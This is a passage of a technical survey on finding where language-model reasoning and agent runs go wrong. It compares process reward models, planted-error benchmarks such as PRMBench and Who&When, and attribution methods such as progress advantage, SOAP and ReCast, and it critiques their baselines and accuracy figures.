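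Those judges date from 2025. Several 2026 tests use newer models, but most of them have the model judge a proof as a whole. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, at 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 76.6% for the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B. Changing the prompt had a larger effect than switching between those models. One prompt that made judges stricter lowered GPT-5.2's performance by 27.3 points.

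Stronger models still have trouble balancing leniency and strictness. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting accepted 112 invalid proofs and rejected 95 valid ones, nearly always because it was too strict. The smaller Intern-S2-Preview-35B accepted 251 invalid proofs and rejected only 17 valid ones.

A model can also judge a proof correctly but explain it poorly. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to tell correct proofs about equations from broken ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.99 out of 1. Its score fell to 0.74 when it also had to explain the correct proofs in detail, and to 0.71 when it had to explain the broken ones too. A developer who wants to know where a proof fails needs a model that can explain broken proofs as well as detect them.

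Breaking the proof into parts is one possible remedy. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model rewrite a proof as separate modules and check each one. This increased the share of documents in which the verifier caught every known error on a benchmark made from research papers, but it only matched the baseline on Hard2Verify.

Whatever its accuracy, a judge looks for the first error, which may not be the failure trigger.

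### First errors in reasoning that corrects itself

ProcessBench and Hard2Verify use solutions written for a reader. Current reasoning models first produce long private reasoning in which they try ideas, notice mistakes and start again. The first error in such text may not affect the result, as in the Qwen3-4B solution that corrected its own arithmetic.

The error that the final answer still depends on is a better target for explaining a failure. Gan and colleagues' definition of a valid state comes close to this, because a state is valid only if the reasoning the model currently relies on contains no unresolved error. The relevant step would be the last one that makes the state invalid and that no later step repairs.

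Little human data exists for training or testing a system to detect repairs, since annotators usually stop at the first error. Gan and colleagues instead had Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of consecutive steps. Their PRM's repair scores were generally higher where Qwen3-32B had labeled a repair, but this shows agreement with another model, which can itself miss errors. Removing the repair probability lowered F1 on ProcessBench by only 1.3 points, but ProcessBench can't measure much of the benefit of including it because the benchmark gives no credit for detecting that a model fixed its mistake.

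A score that depends only on the text so far also can't show whether the model will repair a false step 2,000 tokens later. When the step is written, a PRM can only flag it as false or estimate the chance of a repair. Identifying the error that was never repaired requires reading the rest of the output.

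## Errors planted at a known step

Annotators often disagree about where the first error is, but experimenters can avoid this by planting the error themselves. They usually replace one step of a correct solution with a wrong one and check whether the score falls there. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) planted one verified error in each of 42 correct reasoning traces before asking people to find them, because errors that models make on their own are hard to control.

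The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep or recompute the steps after the error. Suppose someone changes 2³ to 2² in a correct solution to the divisor problem. If the later steps stay the same, the next line is still 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48, which contradicts the altered line. A score that responds only to visible contradictions would drop one step late. If the experimenter recomputes the later steps, the next line is 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36, which follows correctly from the wrong factors.

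Planting an error at a known step determines where the first error is, but not where the failure trigger is, so a perfect value function could still fail the test, as it would in the divisor problem.

The original, correct solution is a useful control. If a score falls by 0.30 at a division in the original and by 0.35 when the division is wrong, the error accounts for only 0.05 of the fall.

### A reward learned from worked examples

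Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behavior. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic to tell good solutions from bad ones at each token. The good set contained expert solutions and any of the model's solutions that reached the expert's answer. The bad set contained the model's other solutions and deliberately corrupted copies of the expert ones. Every token got the label of its whole solution, as with the 2021 verifier. The reward at a token is the log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), where D is the critic's probability that the text belongs to the good set.

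For the localization test, they took correct GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B and swapped one arithmetic operator or changed one number, leaving the final answer unchanged. They predicted the error to be at the token with the largest drop in reward from the previous token. They trained one version of the critic on every token and another on every 15th token, which gives one score per block of 15. The chance figures below are calculated from their reported gains over chance.

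| Critic | Within 1 token (chance) | Within 7 tokens (chance) | Blocks of 15, within 7 tokens (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (11.4%) | 54.9% (31.3%) | 65.5% (52.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% (12.1%) | 80.6% (33.1%) | 86.1% (56.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (11.7%) | 70.3% (31.8%) | 78.9% (52.9%) |

Fanconi and colleagues conclude that the learned rewards show where reasoning first goes wrong. Their main figure is 86.1%, but chance would give 56% on that measure. The results within one token are more convincing, since the critics did four to five times better than chance.

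The training data help to explain this success. An expert solution and its corrupted copy have opposite labels but are identical up to the corruption. The critic must give both the same scores until the corrupted token, where the inputs first differ, so it lowers its loss by changing its score at exactly that token. Training on final answers alone provides no such pairs.

However, the corruptions used in training included flipped operators and slightly changed numbers, the same kinds of error as in the test. The paper shows only selected examples of errors the model made by itself. In one, the reward falls sharply at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". That equation is true, so if the step is wrong, the mistake lies in how the solution applies it to the problem. By contrast, changing one number or operator usually makes an equation false.

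A critic's accuracy at locating errors had little to do with its performance on other tasks. The Llama critic located errors best, but its calibration error on GSM8K was 0.272, compared with 0.073 for the Qwen3-4B critic. When Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewards at every token, it solved 38.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 85.8% when they used only the reward at the last token.

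### Simpler ways to find the altered token

Beating chance is a low standard here because the test altered only numbers and operators, which makes the planted errors easier to guess even without a value function. If a solution has 100 tokens and 20 of them are numbers or operators, a random guess among those 20 finds the altered token 5% of the time, compared with 1% for a guess among all 100.

A stronger baseline would pick the token to which the model gave the lowest probability. The paper's evaluation settings restrict sampling to the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability. If the altered solutions came from these settings, every original token was in that set, while a randomly changed number would usually be outside it. The baseline could then find many of the planted errors without a critic. Fanconi and colleagues don't report this comparison, so it is unclear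 how much of the critics' success came from detecting faulty reasoning and how much from detecting an unlikely token.

They don't report a baseline that guesses a typical position either. Varying where the errors are planted can make such guesses less useful. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) plants false statements in the first half of a chain, in the second half, or evenly throughout, and reports that its search method is robust to the change.

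### Errors confirmed by a symbolic checker

Formal logic gives more control over both the error and what follows it. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) build chains of deductions from rule templates and verify each step with a symbolic prover, a program that checks whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. They then corrupt one step with an error suited to its rule and recompute all the later steps from the corrupted conclusion. If the prover finds that the corrupted conclusion still follows from the earlier steps, they discard the example. They translate the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary language with the same background story.

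In one example, a character called London either grew up near the coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. London grew up far from any coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The corrupted version concludes that London did not. This conclusion breaks the rule but fits the story at least as well as the correct one, so looking for odd text would not reveal the error.

About a fifth of the errors concern the structure of the argument, and the derivability check doesn't cover them. These include repeating an earlier step and using a rule before establishing a fact it requires. In another published example, the chain skips a required fact but still reaches the correct final conclusion, so a good value estimate might hardly change there.

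Chi and Wang asked five language models to judge 100 corrupted chains of 7 to 10 steps.

| Model | Steps judged correctly | First error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.1% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.2% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 47.9% | 16.0% |

Random guessing would pick the right step 10% to 14% of the time, so Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4o did little or no better than chance. A gap as large as the one between the columns can arise even if finding the first error is just ordinary step classification, because mistakes in judging single steps add up. A model that independently judged each step correctly 86.6% of the time would find an error at step 5 only 49% of the time, which is less than GPT-5 achieved. Chi and Wang, however, take the gap as evidence that the task involves more than classifying steps.

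Chi and Wang also trained a PRM on 20,000 such examples and tested it on ProcessBench. Its average F1 was 19.2, up from 4.1 for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and colleagues got 28.9 from Math-Shepherd's rollout labels, though with a different base model. Training on planted logical errors therefore helped the PRM only to a limited extent in finding errors that models had made in mathematics. Chi and Wang acknowledge that their templates may not cover the range of errors in ordinary model reasoning.

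### The planted errors in PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, asked GPT-4o to introduce errors into fully correct solutions from PRM800K, using a different prompt for each kind of error. A ninth category contains only correct solutions, to test whether a PRM accepts different routes to the same answer. The benchmark has 6,216 items with an average of 13.4 steps. Volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged just over 92% of the changes to be correct, so several percent of the known answers may be wrong.

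The scores below combine performance on correct and incorrect steps, and labeling steps at random would score 50.

| Planted error | Average of 14 PRMs | People |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 81.7 |
| Claim that contradicts established facts | 61.5 | 84.8 |
| Contradiction between steps | 58.1 | 85.0 |
| Rule from a setting where it doesn't apply | 56.3 | 81.3 |
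| False claim made with great confidence | 64.2 | 86.1 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 81.6 |
| Subtle change that looks correct | 59.5 | 82.1 |
| None (alternative correct solution) | 95.3 | 96.2 |

The best of the 25 models tested scored 68.8 overall, compared with 83.8 for people. Scores for redundant steps were near random, but this would not be a fault in a model meant to forecast success, since a redundant step can be true and harmless.

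One published example shows that planting an error doesn't always determine where the first error is. The problem asks for a product of cosines, which the solution correctly turns into a product of sines. At step 8, the planted passage introduces the formula for a sum of sines, which doesn't help solve the problem. The benchmark labels steps 8 to 15 as wrong, but steps 8 to 11 state and apply a valid formula. The first false equation is at step 12, which treats sin(π/4) as 1.

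In this example, the Math-Shepherd PRM's scores stay between 72 and 79 out of 100 from step 8 to step 13. They fall most at step 15, where the solution states the right answer, 1/8. Anyone who looked for the error at the largest fall would pick that step instead of the unhelpful formula or the false equation.

Errors in PRMBench are most common at step 5 and become rarer after that, so a test of localization on this data should include a baseline that guesses by position. Song and colleagues also found that PRMs detected later errors more often. They measured this only on wrong steps, so a PRM whose scores drift down over a solution would produce the same pattern without getting better at recognizing errors.

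### Do planted errors stand out?

The planted passage in the sine example mentions the mistake in its last step, which reads, "Therefore, the mistake didn't change the value of x." A scoring model could learn to respond to such wording without checking any mathematics.

PRMBench partly tests whether models can still detect errors when they are written fluently. GPT-4o wrote one set of errors to look correct and another that contradicted established facts. PRMs averaged 59.5 on the disguised errors and 61.5 on the others, while four proprietary language models averaged 65.6 and 72.4. The disguised errors were somewhat harder to detect, but GPT-4o wrote both sets, so even the disguised errors may differ from those a weaker model would make by itself.

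*Reward Under Attack* (2026) changed the style of solutions while keeping their meaning. The scores of two PRMs hardly moved, so the PRMs weren't simply reacting to surface wording. But they detected faulty logic inconsistently. The Qwen PRM failed to penalize solutions that didn't match the question but partly detected invented reasoning, while the Skywork PRM showed the opposite pattern. The paper suggests that PRMs may mainly detect whether a text reads like fluent reasoning.

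Planted errors aren't always easier to find than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tests how well agents find the causes of faults in data pipelines, the programs that move and transform data. GPT-5's top-ranked cause was correct for 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones. The figures were 19% and 45% for GPT-5-mini, and 11% and 10% for GPT-4o-mini. Only ten real incidents were available, and nearly all were mistakes in the pipeline's logic that produced no visible error message. The planted faults were more varied. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but their accuracy on planted faults was a poor estimate of their accuracy on real ones.

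Even when planted errors match a model's own, they may not have the same effect in training. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), the planted multiplication mistakes included nearly all the exact mistakes the model made, but training on them did not lead the model to correct itself. Experimenters may therefore need to reproduce more than the content of an error.

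A fairer localization test would plant only errors that the model could plausibly have made at that point. One could take a wrong step from a failed attempt with the same opening, or require that the model give the wrong token a probability of at least 10%. The least likely token would then be a much weaker clue to the error's location.

### Choosing the first wrong token in real failures

When nobody has planted an error, someone has to decide which token went wrong. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* for failures by small Qwen3 models on math, coding, instruction-following and agent tasks. Four language models each proposed the earliest token at which the output left a correct path, and people checked the cases in which at least two proposals agreed.

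| Task | Agreement expected by chance | Two or more chose the same token | Two or more chose tokens within 3 of each other | People approved, of those within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (EvalPlus) | 7.1% | 57.4% | 86.7% | 97.3% |
| Instructions (IFEval) | 7.7% | 74.3% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| Math (MATH) | 1.2% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 86.4% |

The agreement is far above chance, but requiring only two of the four models to agree is a lenient standard. Four models form six pairs, so the average pair could have agreed exactly on between 9% and 56% of the math failures. The people also saw a proposed token before judging it, which made them more likely to approve it than to pick it if they had searched for the error themselves.

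These errors would be much harder to find by looking for unlikely tokens, because the models always wrote their most likely token, even when it was wrong. Tan and colleagues also kept only cases in which the model gave the wrong token more than 2.7 times the probability of a better alternative, which excludes the near ties that Matteson studied.

The alternative token had to put the output back on a correct path when it replaced the wrong one. Replacing the token is an intervention, but a single successful continuation doesn't measure how much the replacement changed the chance of success. No suitable alternative was found for about two thirds of the instruction-following and agent failures. After all the filters, the share of failures remaining ranged from 17.0% for agent tasks to 40.7% for math. The results therefore describe only the minority of failures that one token can repair.

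Their main analysis asks why the model preferred the wrong token. It starts from the difference between the model's raw scores, ℓ, for the two tokens:

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(alternative)

The method works backward through the network and divides this difference among the input tokens. A positive share means that an input pushed the model toward the wrong token, and a negative share means it pushed toward the alternative. The researchers must specify where the error is before the method can start.

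In one case, the prompt asks for a Shakespearean travel itinerary without commas, and the smallest model writes a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". According to the attribution, the word "commas" in the instruction had too little influence against writing one, while in a larger model the same word counted clearly against it. A value drop at the comma could have identified the wrong token, but it would not have connected the mistake to the instruction.

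The method found no explanation for many of the math failures. In one, a model has written that 1.0175²⁰ is about 1.4 and ranks 0 above the correct 1 as the next digit. Tan and colleagues suggest that explaining this error would require tracing the calculation inside the network at a finer level.

Two annotators also sometimes disagreed on whether the attribution explained a failure. Before discussing their categories, they agreed on 71.4% of the instruction-following cases, 50.0% of the math cases and 47.4% of the coding cases. After discussion, agreement on coding cases rose to 88.2%.

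Interventions gave firmer support. In 60 failures, the researchers masked the input tokens with the highest attribution scores, one by one, until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This worked every time and took 1.7 masked tokens on average. A simpler method based on gradients took 3.7 and failed in a few cases. The masked tokens did affect the model's choice, although abandoning one wrong token doesn't guarantee a right answer. The method explains one token at a time, so Tan and colleagues propose extending it to phrases and whole steps to explain failures that build up gradually.

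## Finding the decisive step in an agent's failed task

A mistake is harder to find in an agent's run than in a math solution. An agent alternates between writing text and taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and reads each result before deciding what to do next. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that runs on software projects often exceed 40 steps, and that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens. An agent can also misread an instruction in its first step, get no error message and carry on until it is stuck in a loop, whereas a conventional program usually stops where it crashes. Many systems also divide the work among several models. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can then pass from model to model until nobody can see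 where it started.

Rollouts are also harder, because they require going back to an earlier point. Feeding text back restores a math solution almost exactly, apart from the replay noise Matteson measured. But as Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, an agent often can't undo sending an email or deleting a file. Even if the environment resets perfectly, running 64 rollouts from the start of a 50-step run and after each step would take more than 3,200 partial reruns.

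### Would correcting the step have saved the run?

The usual test set for this problem is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of GPT-4o agents. The tasks require browsing the web, reading files and writing code. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from teams assembled by an algorithm and last at most 10 turns. The other 58 runs, mostly from a hand-built team, average 52 turns, with a maximum of 130.

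Each run has one label, the decisive step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines step t as a decisive error if the task succeeds when the action at t is replaced with a workable correction, everything before it is kept, and the system continues from there. The label goes to the earliest decisive error.

This is an intervention, but it compares the action with a good alternative instead of the agent's average choice. In the divisor problem, the value drops most at step 3, but the label would go to step 2 because correcting the factorization would probably have saved the attempt.

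The definition also treats the result of a rerun as fixed. If an agent succeeds in 60% of reruns after a correction, whether the step counts as decisive depends on which rerun is used. The definition doesn't limit how helpful the correction can be either, so a detailed enough instruction at step 1 could prevent a mistake at step 12, even if the original step 1 was reasonable.

In practice, annotators can't run the test. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators have neither a replacement action known to be right nor a way to regenerate the run from it. The labels therefore record people's judgments about what would have happened.

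### Scoring actions by what training changed

In June 2026, Oh and colleagues proposed a score that needs no reruns or step labels. It compares a model after reinforcement learning, π, with a reference version from before it, π_ref. The score of token a after text s is

log π(a|s) − log π_ref(a|s)

Oh and colleagues give each token a score, which they call "progress advantage". The score is positive if training made the token more likely and negative if training made it less likely. They combine the scores within each step, for example by averaging them, and blame the step with the lowest result.

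The link to value comes from a common form of training, which rewards the model for success but charges it a penalty for straying from the reference. The penalty for each token is β times the log-ratio above, where β sets how much straying costs. At any point s, the best policy is the one that maximizes

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s))]

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward after action a, minus the penalties still to come. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a multiplier μ. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives

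Q(s, a) − β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − β − μ = 0

So the expression in square brackets equals β + μ for every action at s. Its average over actions is the same number, and that average is the value V(s) of the best policy. Rearranging gives

β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − V(s) = A(s, a)

For example, suppose an agent has one choice left, between an action that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 30% of the time. The reference picks each half the time, and β is 0.3. The best policy picks the better action 88% of the time. Multiplied by β, the two log-ratios are 0.17 and −0.43, and their difference of 0.60 is exactly the difference in success rates. The average score over this policy's choices is 0.10 instead of zero, because V also includes the penalty.

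The derivation still works when the environment is random, because Q averages over whatever the environment might do. The score therefore ignores luck.

### When training falls short of the optimum

The proof requires training to have found the best possible policy, which real training doesn't do. Oh and colleagues assume that public models come close to it. They acknowledge that this is hard to check, because developers rarely publish their training details.

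If the trained model is not optimal, the log-ratio still measures what training changed, but that change may have little to do with success. For example, training may have made the model more polite or changed how it formats requests to other software. An unusual but useful action could then get a low score because of its wording.

This problem can't be detected from the formula alone. For any two models that give every token nonzero probability, we can define the reward for each token as β times its log-ratio. Under that reward, the trained model is optimal, every value is zero, and the formula holds exactly. The log-ratio is therefore always an advantage for some reward, but that reward may have nothing to do with the task.

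Many developers clip each update instead of using an explicit penalty, so that the model can't move too far at once. Oh and colleagues prove that the model stays close to its reference if clipping bounds the ratio between the two. In ordinary PPO, however, clipping bounds each update relative to the model just before it, so many small updates can add up to a large change. Even if the model stayed close to the reference, it wouldn't necessarily be optimal.

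The choice of reference causes further trouble. Developers often don't release the version from which reinforcement learning started, so Oh and colleagues had to use what was public. For Qwen3.5-9B they used the base model. If the developer first fine-tuned that model on example answers, producing a version π_SFT, the score is a sum:

log(π/π_base) = log(π/π_SFT) + log(π_SFT/π_base)

Only the first term on the right comes from reinforcement learning. The other reflects the style and content of the examples.

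Oh and colleagues tested this by training a small model on the puzzle Sokoban, so that they knew the true reference. They sampled 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles and used the score to choose one attempt per puzzle. With the true reference, the chosen attempt succeeded on every puzzle. With the base model as the reference, the score beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. On FrozenLake, a game in which the intended move happens only 80% of the time, even with the true reference, the score did much worse than the best possible choice, as expected for a score that doesn't account for luck.

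The scoring models in the Who&When test also differed from GPT-4o, which generated the failed runs. Even an exact advantage would therefore show what the scoring model should have done, given its own later choices and training reward, rather than where GPT-4o's chance of success fell.

### The final result does not fix the division of credit

One might hope that enough data on how runs ended would settle which steps to blame. It can't. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and add Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁) to the reward rₜ for step t. Over a run of T steps, every intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

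Σ (rₜ + Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁)) = Σ rₜ + Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero at the start and end of every run, all the totals stay the same but the step scores can change completely. Suppose three steps have scores of −0.10, −0.40 and −0.10. Let Φ be 0.35 after step 2 and zero elsewhere. The scores become −0.10, −0.05 and −0.45. The total is still −0.60, but the lowest score has moved from step 2 to step 3. An agent's state includes everything that has happened so far, so Φ can take a different value for every partial run. For any single run, we can therefore choose Φ to produce any step scores that add up to the same total.

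We therefore need an extra rule, and the advantage provides one. Adding the Φ terms lowers both Q(s, a) and V(s) by Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, doesn't change. For a perfectly trained model, the log-ratio gives the same division whichever Φ the developer added to the reward. But this division depends on the policy and its reference, so a different pair of models would divide the same failure differently.

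When the environment isn't random, β times the log-ratios along a run add up to the final reward minus V(s₀), as in the ledger of value drops. Oh and colleagues show that this equality fails when the environment is random. The difference comes from changes in value caused by chance in the environment, which the log-ratios leave out.

### How well the log-ratio found the labeled step

On Who&When, Oh and colleagues report that progress advantage outperformed scores based on the model's confidence and general-purpose reward models. They also report that it rivaled AgenTracer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 2,500 failures with step labels, on the hand-built team's runs, but they make no such claim for the shorter runs. Jin and colleagues list AgenTracer's accuracy on the hand-built team's runs as 20.7%, so a method with that accuracy would pick the wrong step about four times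 out of five.

Some of those misses may come from the setup. Oh and colleagues kept only the last 16,384 tokens of each run, so the method couldn't score the earliest steps of a very long run or identify any of them as decisive.

The same score was better at predicting whether a whole run would succeed. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 across four models, and for three of them it beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. On retail tasks, the judge was far better for three of the four models. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of 25 ways to combine token and step scores in each setting.

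The average scores of successful and failed runs differed from the beginning on airline tasks, but only near the end on retail tasks. Oh and colleagues explain that a single late action often determines the outcome of a retail task, in which case a late drop in the score would be correct. But the same pattern would appear if runs went wrong earlier and the score dropped only late, and averages over many runs can't show which happened.

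### Looking for unusual steps instead

Several methods look for the decisive step without estimating value. In July 2026, Yeh and colleagues represented each step of a run by a language model's internal activations and trained a small network, OAT, on about 80 successful runs to reproduce the path that the activations follow. They attribute a failure to the steps where the activations are furthest from the path OAT predicts.

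When OAT made three guesses per run, they included the labeled step in Who&When 45.1% of the time. Three different random guesses would have included it about 41% of the time, compared with 13.7% for one. Other researchers allowed OAT only one guess and found that it performed close to chance. Unfamiliarity is an unreliable sign of a mistake, because a correct step can be unfamiliar and a plausible mistake may look familiar.

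Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues learned from failed runs instead. Their method, SOAP (October 2026), collects the activations for every step in a set of failed runs and finds the main directions in which they lie. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so those directions mostly describe ordinary steps. SOAP gives a high error score to any step that projects only weakly onto a selected group of those directions.

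By itself, this score often peaks too late. In one run it was highest at the final turn, which merely repeated the wrong answer, while the decisive error was four steps earlier. SOAP therefore passes part of each step's score back to the earlier steps it draws on:

new score of step i = S(i) + γ × (weighted average of later steps' scores)

The weights come from the model's attention, a measure of how much each later step draws on step i, and γ sets the strength of the correction. On that run, the correction moved the highest score to the labeled step. Across three test splits of the shorter Who&When runs, it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%, or 16 more correct answers out of 189. Weighting all later steps equally raised it only to 40.2%. On the hand-built team's runs, the attention-weighted correction added just one correct answer out of 87.

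SOAP's reference data has no step labels, but Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues chose SOAP's settings using labels on a fifth of the runs (about 25 of the shorter runs and 12 of the longer ones). They also tried picking the step with the least probable text. On the shorter runs, this found the labeled step only 3.7% of the time, which is worse than chance. Unlikely text may still reveal a planted arithmetic error, but these failures occurred naturally.

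Other methods learn directly from labeled failures. Jin and colleagues found that a model's activations at the decisive step differ little from those at other steps. They then trained ReCast to increase the difference, using 1,496 labeled failures and 1,044 successful runs. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a ranker to score the labeled step above the others in the same run. The ranker used much simpler features, counts of words and short strings of characters.

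### Accuracy on the same failures

The table shows the share of Who&When runs in which each method's single guess matched the labeled step. None of these methods had access to the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Step labels used | Algorithm-built teams | Mostly hand-built team | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | None | 16.4% | 5.8% | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step | None | 32.0% | 19.0% | Jin and colleagues |
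| CHIEF with DeepSeek V4 Flash | None | 39.8% | 24.1% | Jin and colleagues |
| OAT with Qwen3.5-27B | None | 9.7% | 5.2% | Jin and colleagues |
| ReCast with Qwen3.5-27B | Training | 45.4% | 33.3% | Jin and colleagues |
| OAT with Qwen3.5-9B | None | 16.7% | 10.1% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| ErrorProbe with Qwen3.5-9B | None | 39.7% | 21.8% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| SOAP with Qwen3.5-9B | Choosing settings | 47.6% | 34.5% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
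| RecordRoute | Training | 37.5% | Not tested | Duan and colleagues |

CHIEF and ErrorProbe both use a language model as a judge. CHIEF has the model draw a graph of which steps depended on which and reason backward through it. ErrorProbe splits the work between one model that proposes causes and others that investigate them.

The test setups differ enough that small gaps between scores mean little. Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on their own data and tested it on 182 of the 184 runs, while SOAP's figures come from random halves of each set. RecordRoute was trained on other runs from the same set of 126. On the hand-built team's set, a single run changes a score by 1.7 percentage points, so SOAP and ReCast are effectively tied. The choice of underlying model can matter more than the method. In Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' test, CHIEF found 24.1% of the hand-built team's errors with DeepSeek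 V4 Flash but only 3.4% with Qwen3.5-9B. A stronger judge could therefore change how the methods rank.

Accuracy on inserted errors is much higher and can be misleading. On Who&When Pro, a larger set of failures made by inserting errors into runs, ReCast found 91.4% of the errors, and RecordRoute found 90.9% using little more than word counts. On TraceElephant, a set of natural failures, RecordRoute found 27.1%. The inserted errors seem to leave traces specific to each agent system. When Duan and colleagues tested RecordRoute on systems absent from its training data, its accuracy on Who&When Pro fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% from always guessing the last step.

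On this evidence, value-like scores don't beat the alternatives at finding the labeled step. Progress advantage apparently does about as well as AgenTracer on the hand-built team's runs, while SOAP and ReCast find roughly a third of the errors there. Progress advantage is appealing because it needs only two versions of one model, with no labels or collection of failures.

The comparison can't show which method best explains why the runs failed. Accurate values can disagree with such labels, as Shen and colleagues found with labels from AI judges. None of the comparisons in the table included rerunning the agent from before and after the blamed steps.

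### Failures with several causes

A single label also can't describe a run that failed for several reasons. Yeh and colleagues therefore count a step as contributing to the failure if it was wrong given what the agent knew, nothing later corrected it, and it played a part in the result. They don't require that correcting that step alone would have saved the run.

They marked all such steps in 88 failed runs by a single agent that used external tools. OAT's three guesses covered 70.6% of the marked steps on average, but only 32.1% of the guesses were right. Its F1 score was 0.420, compared with 0.181 for GPT-5. A standard outlier detector that scored each step separately reached 0.411, so modeling the path of a successful run added very little. GPT-5 named at least one marked step in 25.0% of the runs, while a single random guess did so in 28.4%.

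Yeh and colleagues didn't test a value-like score on these runs. In principle, drops in value can show how blame is divided among several steps, which a single label can't do. Blaming only the lowest-scoring step, as in progress advantage, discards that information.

Even exact value drops can miss a cause, though. Suppose an agent has to add the revenues of two companies. It looks up the first figure correctly 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, independently, so its chance of success starts at 0.40. In one run it gets both figures wrong. The value falls from 0.40 to 0 at the first lookup and doesn't change at the second, because the task has already failed. Unlike in the divisor problem, either error alone was enough to cause the failure, but the whole drop is assigned to the earlier one. A developer who made the first lookup perfectly reliable would still see the agent fail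 half the time.
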